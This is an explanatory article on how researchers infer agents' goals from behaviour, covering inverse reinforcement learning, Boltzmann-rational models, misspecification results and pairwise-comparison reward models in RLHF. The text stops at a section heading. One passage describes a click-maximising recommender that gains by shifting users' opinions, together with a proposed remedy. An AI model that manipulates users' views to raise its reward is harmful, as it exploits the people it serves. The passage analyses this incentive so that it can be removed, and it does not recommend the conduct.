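# When researchers substitute convenient objectives for an agent's true incentives

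## What does it mean to replace an agent's incentives with a convenient objective?

An agent is any person or system whose behaviour a researcher is trying to explain or predict, such as a shopper, a driver, a person grading a chatbot's answers, or an AI system. Researchers can record what an agent does but not its incentives, so they usually assume that it maximises some simpler quantity, which they adjust until it fits the recorded behaviour. A surrogate objective is a tractable loss or reward used in this way, in place of the agent's actual incentives. Economists do something similar when they infer "revealed preferences" from people's choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace the same habit through much of machine learning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgments of their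 answers.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use the example of Mr Jones, who has seen the weather forecast and is deciding whether to water his lawn. He wants green grass, but he also wants to save water. His policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as watering on nine dry mornings in ten and never when rain is forecast. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step of behaviour. One for Mr Jones might add points for green grass and subtract points for water used.

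A loss is a number that a training procedure is designed to reduce. Suppose a program predicts whether Mr Jones will water his grass. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to what he did. If the program put 90% on watering, the loss is about 0.1 if he watered and 2.3 if he did not. The condition of the grass is not part of the calculation. A program can bring this loss close to its minimum using only the correlation between dry forecasts and a running sprinkler.

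### Incentives come from a goal and a situation

An incentive is what an agent's goal gives it reason to do in its actual situation, given its options and beliefs. The idea comes from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which holds that a goal and an environment together induce incentives. In one of its examples, a program that plays the video game Pong for points has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and therefore to learn where those places are. The program's goal is only to score, and it has reason to learn the opponent's weak spots because it faces an opponent.

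Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out incentives systematically. These are networks of variables joined by arrows of cause and effect, with no loops. In the definition given by *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), chance variables describe the environment, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and utility variables represent what the agent wants. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it chooses. In Mr Jones's diagram, arrows run from the weather to the forecast and from the forecast to the sprinkler decision, and both the weather and the sprinkler affect the grass, which is his utility. He may also notice whether the newspaper has come, but he learns nothing about the grass from that, so he has no reason to take it into account.

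*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a simple test for whether a diagram allows an agent to have an instrumental control incentive on a variable, meaning a reason to influence it as a means to utility. The diagram allows this exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility. Mr Jones, for example, has no such incentive on the weather, even though he would like to control it, because no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather.

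The test is more revealing for a system that picks posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system can gain by shifting those opinions even though its designers never asked for that. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path through the user's opinions, while the system still has an incentive to offer posts the user would like. The test can establish from the arrows alone that an incentive is possible, but it cannot rank incentives by strength, and somebody has to know the arrows first.

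### Four places where a surrogate can be wrong

If an agent's incentives depend on its goal, its beliefs about the world, its options, and how it decides, an analyst can misdescribe them by getting any of these wrong.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An analyst who assumes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A better account of the person's goal can be at most one percentage point more accurate, and small errors elsewhere in that account could wipe out the gain.

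An analyst can also misread what an agent wants by assuming that its beliefs are correct. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an analyst who assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players crashed often and flew as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers fitted a version of the game's physics under which the players' commands would have been closer to optimal, and this version ran slower than the real game. They then used software to translate each command from the fitted physics into the real one. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less, which is decent evidence that the fitted physics was close to what they believed. In a separate simulation,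 a standard method for inferring rewards failed when it assumed correct beliefs and succeeded when it used the fitted ones. To learn the beliefs, however, the researchers needed tasks on which they already knew what the agent wanted.

An analyst can also be wrong about the agent's options. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shop stocks two packs of peanuts and the shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper weighed both will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. When Freedman and colleagues gave simulated robots randomly wrong option sets, the median harm to the robots' later behaviour was zero in every class of error they tried, but in one class a few very bad cases raised the average. The worst kind of case arises when the analyst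 wrongly thinks the agent could have taken the best option, and so counts the agent's choice as a rejection of what it would have liked most.

Finally, a convenient objective can misdescribe how the agent decides. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, they take the $100. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which the pull of a reward rises steeply as it gets close. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes such an agent, Alice, on a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. She sets out for the cafe by the shortest road, passes a donut shop and goes in. No consistent preference explains her route, since someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch.

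### The standard formula for imperfect choice

To get from preferences to predicted actions, an analyst needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's preferences produce its behaviour. Misspecification is a mismatch between that assumption and how the agent really behaves. The simplest behavioural model has the agent always choose the best option, which no real person does. The most popular model that allows for error, according to *Human irrationality* (2021), treats people as Boltzmann-rational, a name borrowed from a distribution in statistical mechanics. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

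P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Dividing each exponential by the sum over all the options gives the probability that the agent picks that option. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, its probability of picking the best option approaches 100%. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β times the difference in value. If one option is better by 1 unit, an agent with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and an agent with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

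Much of the formula's appeal is practical. It is smooth, so a computer can calculate how a small change in the assumed values would alter the probability of the recorded choices, and improve the values step by step. This makes it easy to fit by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. (This is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss from the sprinkler example.) The formula also allows for mistakes. If we assumed the agent always chose optimally, a single mistake would permanently rule out its true reward function, but under this formula a mistake only makes that function somewhat less likely.

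*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also showed that one version of the Boltzmann formula covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off. Someone who hits the off switch could have done nothing, so the robot can treat the act as a choice between having it stop now and letting it carry out what it was about to do. The paper also gives a theoretical justification for the formula. If an analyst knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, the Boltzmann formula is the least committal distribution that fits, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

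The formula handles systematic mistakes badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice treats β as a fixed level of noise, and so treats every departure from the best choice as random. But people's errors often follow patterns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities. For any positive β, the formula assigns a higher probability to the more valuable option, so if a person regularly gives in to something she values less, researchers who use the formula will infer that she values it more.

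Evans and colleagues gave their program three outings in which an agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. Their own model, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. That is not far above even, as it should be after three observations, but it favours the opposite conclusion. When 120 people rated explanations for routes like Alice's, having seen her choose the cafe before, they too favoured the ones about temptation.

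### Three conclusions from one surrogate

Analysts use surrogates to infer what an agent will do in familiar conditions, what it will do in changed conditions, and what it wants. A surrogate can correctly predict behavior in familiar conditions but still lead to wrong conclusions about the other two.

Suppose Mr Jones, with the same two options, really is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. On a dry morning, watering adds 3.2 units of value through greener grass and loses 1 unit through water use. The net gain is 2.2, so he waters 90% of the time. An analyst who has records of the sprinkler and the forecast, but has never looked at the lawn, writes down that Mr Jones likes running a sprinkler on dry mornings and values it at 2.2. This surrogate also gives 90%, so it matches his behaviour exactly on ordinary dry mornings, and a thousand more such mornings would not show that it is wrong.

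Then a neighbour's hose leaks overnight and soaks the lawn, and Mr Jones can see this. Watering would now do nothing for the grass and would still leave him 1 unit worse off, so the chance that he waters drops to 27%. The surrogate still predicts a 90% chance. It also misrepresents what he wants, so a machine that used it to help him would run the sprinkler over the soaked lawn every dry morning, using up water he would rather save.

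How much this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that we need to know an agent's true intentions to understand it, but not necessarily to imitate it. They also prove that, for the standard behavioural models, ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the inferred reward is used in the environment it was inferred from, but that this guarantee does not extend to a new environment.

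An analyst can also get the second conclusion right and the third wrong. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke at home, on holiday and after cigarette prices rise, but an analyst who took those predictions as evidence of what the smoker values would still be wrong.

### Surrogates for people and surrogates for AIs

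The substitution runs in two directions. In one, the agent is a human whose behaviour is recorded but whose goal is unknown, and researchers use a surrogate for that person to build or test an AI. When a demonstrator drives a car or flies a drone, researchers either infer a reward function from the record (inverse reinforcement learning) or train a policy to copy the recorded actions (behavioural cloning). When a rater, a person who compares or scores outputs, picks the better of two answers, researchers treat the pick as a Boltzmann-rational choice by someone maximising a hidden reward. Developers often test how an AI agent will do with customers by using a user simulator, a program that plays the human and is now usually another language model.

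In the other direction, the agent is an AI and the analyst starts with the objective. Developers know what their training procedure rewards because they wrote it, so analysts may treat that reward as if it were the trained system's goal and derive the system's incentives from it. Causal influence diagrams make the derivation exact. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method that pairs short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, applies the path test to a sequence of actions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the system has an incentive at each action to control the state that action leads to and every later state and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the immediate state and the rewards for that step.

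Theorems like this one show which behaviour the training objective rewards, but establishing whether a trained network has adopted that objective as its goal requires empirical evidence. Everitt and colleagues write that incentives are only some of the factors that shape a system's behaviour, with others including computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm.

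## When does a wrong model of the agent still reveal what it wants?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An analyst observes the agent's policy, assumes a model of how the agent chooses actions, and solves for a reward function that would produce that policy under the model.

Mr Jones waters on 90% of dry mornings, so his odds of watering are 9 to 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent's odds equal the exponential of β times the difference in value between watering and not watering. With β = 1, that difference is ln 9, the 2.2 units from before. An analyst who assumed β = 3 would get 0.73 from the same record.

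Most behaviour takes several steps, and then the analyst needs two more assumptions. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next situation. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Together with the reward function, they give the full value Q of taking action a in situation s:

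Q(s, a) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected Q of the best action in the next situation

Q now takes the place of value in the Boltzmann formula. The analyst estimates the choice probabilities, converts them into differences in Q, and subtracts the part of Q that comes from the future, which leaves the immediate reward. The subtraction relies on the analyst's assumptions about the dynamics and the discount factor, so an error in either carries over into the inferred reward.

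*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) analyses a procedure of this kind, with one stage that estimates the policy and another that learns the values. It bounds the error that each stage adds when data are limited. If the agent does not follow the assumed behavioural model, the calculation still has a well-defined answer, but that answer may not be the agent's reward function, and the analyst could not tell from the answer alone.

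### Several rewards can produce one policy

An agent's reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is usually only partially identifiable, even when the behavioural model is right.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 9 for reaching a halfway point and a penalty of 10 one step later, when it leaves. Discounted by one step, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel and the agent behaves as if neither existed. Researchers call this potential shaping. Similarly, if an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, the agent will act the same whether the outcomes give rewards of 10 and 0 or 5 each.

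Skalse and Abate prove that for a Boltzmann-rational agent these are the only kinds of ambiguity, alone or combined. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies in the original environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there. If the agent always chooses optimally, the ambiguity is much greater, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but almost never how the others compare. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reports similar ambiguity in inferring what the agent believes about the world.

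### Preferences and mistakes

So far the analyst has known how the agent makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the analyst has to infer this as well. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They also assumed that the analyst knows the policy perfectly, so further observation could not help.

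Any reward function fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose Alice set out for the vegetarian cafe and ended up in the donut shop. Perhaps she wants nothing, and her planner would take her along that route whatever her preferences were. Perhaps she plans perfectly and wants only to take the steps she took. Or perhaps she wants to avoid all of those steps and always chooses the worst way to get what she wants. Each account predicts all her behaviour. If a machine tried to serve her without further assumptions, then whatever policy it followed, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

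Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out the three silly accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of the three accounts, so they are all close to the simplest possible.

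A sensible account of Alice probably also has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would also need many judgements about what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about these across and within cultures, and even with their own earlier answers.

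Armstrong and Mindermann state this last step as a conjecture, and their evidence for it is mostly qualitative. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol. We can be more confident that simplicity cannot distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite, even if sensible accounts turn out to be simpler than the conjecture implies. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in any account of her and give her a planner that reverses it back, her behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

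An analyst therefore has to make assumptions that no record of behaviour can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People make such assumptions all the time, and the fact that we often agree about when someone else has made a mistake suggests that we share many of them. The analyst could sensibly ask Alice what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, so the analyst would have to assume something about how well she knows herself and how honestly she replies.

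### Wrong models that still give the right ranking

If some assumption is unavoidable and none will be exactly right, we need to know which errors are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up as follows. The agent has a true reward function R\*, and g is its real way of turning a reward function into a policy. The analyst observes the policy g(R\*) but assumes a different behavioural model, f. The analyst then settles on a reward function R that explains the policy under this model:

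f(R) = g(R\*)

The model f is robust to the true model g if every R the analyst could reach in this way is equivalent to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, R and R\* must have the same optimal policies. Under the stricter one, they must rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. The analysis assumes unlimited data.

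Under the stricter standard, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rationality can safely be wrong only about β, which the papers call the temperature. A wrong β just multiplies every inferred value by the same positive number, so the analyst who assumed β = 3 for Mr Jones still concludes that he prefers watering on dry mornings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to treat an expert with an unexpected β as one with a rescaled reward. The expert's suboptimality then grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors in β have little effect.

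The wrong scale does cause errors when the analyst compares inferred values with values from another source. Suppose nobody will water Mr Jones's lawn unless he pays a gardener a fee worth 1 unit to him. He should accept, because watering is worth 2.2 units to him. A machine that has inferred a value of 0.73 would turn the gardener away.

Overestimating someone's rationality is also risky when data are scarce. Suppose an analyst knows that a person prefers either tea or coffee by 1 unit, considers both equally likely, and sees one choice. If the person's real rationality β is 1, they pick the drink they prefer 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes β = 3 will be 95% sure of the answer but wrong 27% of the time. If the real β is 3 and the analyst assumes 1, the analyst will be only 73% sure of a conclusion that is right 95% of the time. That wastes data but seldom leads to a confident mistake.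 With enough choices, both analysts will learn which drink the person prefers.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for a much larger class of agents. The agent only has to take every action with some positive probability and take the best actions most often. Suppose an agent has three options worth 10, 9 and 0. It picks the best one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rationality will correctly identify the best option but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good. If the best option later disappears, a machine that relies on this analysis will have no reason to choose the option worth 9 over the one worth 0.

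Agents who regularly give in to temptation fall outside even this larger class, because in some situations their most frequent choice is not their best one.

An analyst who assumes that the agent always chooses optimally has no margin for error under either standard. If the agent chooses in any other way, however similar, the analyst is not guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate examine a third common model, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. Under the stricter standard, the analyst can be wrong only about the size of the bonus.

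### A harmless difference in what the agent minimises

An analyst can also be wrong about the objective an agent is minimising without drawing any wrong conclusion. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients who may have a disease, and she considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If p is the probability that a patient is ill, the expected loss is 4p from not treating and 1 − p from treating, so she should treat whenever p is above 20%. An analyst who sees her switch at 20% can infer the 4 to 1 ratio.

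Now suppose she learned her rule by minimising a smoother loss, as a machine learning system would. She gives each patient a score z, treats when it is positive, and chooses the score to minimise

4p × ln(1 + exp(−z)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 + exp(z))

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = ln(4p / (1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p is above 20%. She treats the same patients as before, so an analyst who thinks she is minimising the original cost will still infer the right preferences. The inference is right because she can choose the best score for each patient separately. If she had to use one crude rule for everyone, such as a cut-off on a single test result, the best cut-off could differ between the two losses.

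### Errors about patience and about the world

Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose an agent can have a prize worth 1 now or a prize worth 3 in two steps. The agent halves a reward's value for each step it waits, so the later prize is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to it now, and it takes the 1. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from this choice that the later prize is worth less than 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23, when it is actually worth 3.

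The analyst then builds a machine to choose for a patient person with the same tastes, whose discount factor really is 0.9. The later prize is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 to this person today, but the machine will always take the earlier prize of 1.

If the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and picks the immediate prize 56% of the time, an analyst can infer that the agent values it 0.25 more than the delayed prize when choosing. If the analyst knows that the immediate prize is worth 1, they will put the delayed prize's value at the time of choice at 0.75, then divide by 0.81 to estimate its full value as 0.93. This estimate ranks the two prizes in the wrong order, and more data would only make the analyst more certain of it.

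Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can do serious harm. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in their 2023 paper and left the analysis to later work. In their longer 2024 paper, they measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they are opposites. This distance limits how much an agent could lose by maximising one instead of the other. They show that, for a very broad class of behavioural models, including all the standard ones, any error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, the point at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The result requires only that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next.

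The reason is potential shaping. In an example from the same paper, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point. Suppose its discount factor is 0.90 and the direct route is better by 1 unit. Now add a bonus of 900 for reaching the halfway point and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. For this agent the two cancel, since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so no amount of data could show whether they belong in its reward function. A planner that uses 0.89 instead will value the penalty at 890, so stopping gains it 10 units, enough to reverse the choice. If the error in the discount factor were ten times smaller, a bonus and penalty ten times larger would have the same effect.

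The same holds for the dynamics. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give 1 on average, so the agent has the same reason to go right under either. If the grid stops being slippery and the agent always moves straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second penalises it. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics can allow mistakes this large.

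These examples may look contrived, since few people secretly want to gain 900 and then lose 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions on the reward function can remove some of the counterexamples. For example, if we know that the agent cares about only one kind of event, its reward function cannot contain a hidden bonus and charge that cancel. In the case of the two prizes, an analyst who knows that only the prizes matter, and who assumes a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5, will make only a small error, estimating the later prize at 2.88 instead of 3. But such a restriction helps only if it is true of the agent.

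Some mistakes about an agent's beliefs also matter less over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from an agent that is still learning which of several options has the highest reward. In one simulation with four options and 2,000 rounds, the analyst was wrong about how uncertain the agent initially was about one option. The resulting errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank as the agent gained experience, because its starting beliefs had less influence on its choices. An analyst who is wrong about the agent's patience cannot count on the errors shrinking, because learning about its options does not make an agent more patient.

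### Errors about the available options

An analyst also has to know what else the agent could have done. Freedman and colleagues point out that if the agent does something the analyst thought impossible, the analyst knows the model is wrong and can fall back on a safe default. The mistake is harder to catch when the agent's choice is one the analyst thought possible.

Some wrong models of the agent do no harm on average. Suppose the agent's real set of options and the analyst's assumed set both contain the best option, but one set is larger than the other. Swapping the two sets turns any harm to the machine's later performance into an equal benefit, so the effects cancel if the analyst is as likely to include too many options as too few. They may not cancel for a particular analyst, who may always err in the same direction.

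In another example, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route across a grid with patches of lava and a goal square. People tend to think of a goal as the place to finish, so this person considered only routes that ended there, the best of which was long and ran through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Its assumption was wrong only about this one route, but as a result it formed badly wrong beliefs about the person's preferences and lost 0.67 units of reward, in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

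### How small errors in the model affect the inferred reward

The guarantees that Skalse and Abate look for must hold for every possible reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion about whether the inferred reward improves as the model of the human improves. They measured the model's error by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's true probability of taking an action to the probability the model predicts, averaged over the agent's choices. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right, and about 0.04 if someone waters on 90% of mornings and the model predicts 80%.

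Their first result is negative and applies to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, any assumed model and any amount of error above zero, they can construct an agent whose policy differs from the model by no more than that amount, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows.

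Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1. An unknown parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether it gets more reward from low numbers or high ones. The analyst sees it pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and only for such values of θ does the agent have a bias that makes it wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing the interval brings the agent's policy closer to the assumed model, but the inference remains as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues consider such agents unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the exact actions in the dataset. That seems fair, since real biases do not depend on which of a person's actions an analyst happened to record.

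Their positive result relies on a condition called strong log-concavity. Consider the logarithm of the probability of an action as a function of the reward parameters. The condition is that this curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c, for both the real agent and the model. They then prove that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × weighted KL divergence

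where "weighted" means averaged over the situations that the agent actually visits. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

The guarantee weakens as c shrinks, because its multiplier is 2/c. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and two options, the curve bends by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of either option. This is 0.25 when the agent is indifferent and about 0.01 when it picks one option 99% of the time. If the analyst has to allow for preferences that strong, the multiplier rises to about 200, because an agent that nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly it prefers that option. The condition behind the guarantee can also fail entirely in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues give a small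 grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

They also derive upper limits on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. These limits grow in proportion to the error, but the multipliers can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, which rules out almost nothing.

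The experiments are therefore the better evidence for optimism. In three gridworlds, Hong and colleagues simulated agents that could head for a distant goal past lava or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agents either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. The analyst had to infer the value of the goal, which was 3. In both cases, small errors in the analyst's model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred value. They found the same in Lunar Lander, where the analyst had to infer the landing pad's position from agents that misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

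They then recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model that assumed near-optimal play and mixed in more and more of the imitated human policy. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the mixture approached human play, and small remaining errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

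This is encouraging, but it has limits. In every experiment, the analyst had to infer only one number. The "human" was one policy fitted to the pooled records of 10 people. The model improved by moving straight towards the truth, which real researchers cannot arrange because they do not know the truth. A model can also get better at predicting actions while staying wrong about the goal, like the one that attributed 99 days of boring work to enjoyment.

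### Reconciling the two readings

Skalse and Abate conclude that researchers should be cautious about using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, whereas Hong and colleagues conclude that work on better human models will be worthwhile. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' analysis for measuring the plain distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can be close on this measure but rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that the analysis assumes only one reward function fits the data best and does not establish how often strong log-concavity holds.

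The theorems are still compatible. Adding a bonus and a charge that cancel doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the logarithm of each action's probability stays the same. The curve is therefore flat in that direction, c is zero, and the guarantee from Hong and colleagues does not apply. Their condition excludes the kind of reward function that Skalse and Abate use to show how badly inference can go wrong. The condition is reasonable when an analyst needs to find one or two quantities, such as the position of a landing pad, and already knows the rest. It fails when the analyst allows any reward function and plans to use the result in a new setting.

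One of the pessimistic results deserves less weight than the others. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward function into its opposite. The proof uses agents that are almost indifferent. If someone picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time, a slight error in the record could make them seem to prefer coffee. But if they really are almost indifferent, they lose very little when a machine brings them the wrong drink. The mistake is serious only if they care a lot and choose very unreliably. An analyst cannot distinguish that case from near-indifference using the choices alone, because a low β (unreliable choice) and a small difference in value produce the same behaviour.

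Before collecting any data, an analyst can check for the more serious problem by looking for changes to the reward function that would leave the predicted behaviour the same but alter the machine's plans in the environment where it will operate. If such changes exist, the analyst can narrow down the reward functions that fit by observing the agent in several environments with different dynamics, or establish some of the values by other means. But more environments will not necessarily expose a systematic mistake in the agent's reasoning because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, an agent that plans badly in the same way everywhere can look just like one that plans well and wants something else.

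## What do people's comparisons of two behaviours measure?

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to give each a score. In RLHF, a rater therefore compares two chatbot answers, or two short videos of a robot, and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is.

The reward model gives each output a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians, turns a pair of scores into a prediction:

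P(rater picks A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, so if A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that the rater will pick A 73% of the time. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the logarithmic loss from the sprinkler example. In this case it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss across all the comparisons.

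The formula reduces everything a rater cares about to one number per output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the formula because it gives a simple loss, and does not claim that it captures all the variation in people's preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when raters' choices do not follow the formula, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the raters' actual choice frequencies, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the pairs they compared.

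Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time, and A to C 75% of the time. No set of scores can match all three figures, because odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit predicts 68%, 68% and 82%. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs exactly and predicts 90% for A over C. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers chose to show.

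A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the score measures people's preferences either. Developers can make the formula hold by drawing every winning answer from one program and every losing answer from another. Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first program's probability of writing the answer and the second's, regardless of what anyone thinks of the answer.

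### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

When behaviour unfolds over time, raters usually compare segments, which are short stretches of it, because nobody can easily compare two drives that each last for hours. The formula then needs a score for a whole segment. According to Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, most of the literature uses the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

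P(rater picks segment 1) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that this leaves out much of what people look at. In one of their examples, the first segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash steers away with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it ends before any damage occurs. Most people would probably prefer the second.

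They proposed that raters judge segment regret, which is how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available during it. Let V\*(s) be the most reward that the agent could expect to collect from situation s onwards. If every action has a certain outcome, then

segment regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

P(rater picks segment 1) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

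Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two segments both start five steps away. The agent takes two steps away from the goal in the first segment and two steps towards it in the second. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts a 50/50 split. The best possible return from either start is −5. The first segment ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The second ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The regret model predicts that raters will pick the second segment with probability logistic(4), or about 98%.

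When outcomes depend on luck, the regret of each step is V\*(s) − Q(s, a), the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but the purchase still counts as a bad decision.

### Testing the two models on people

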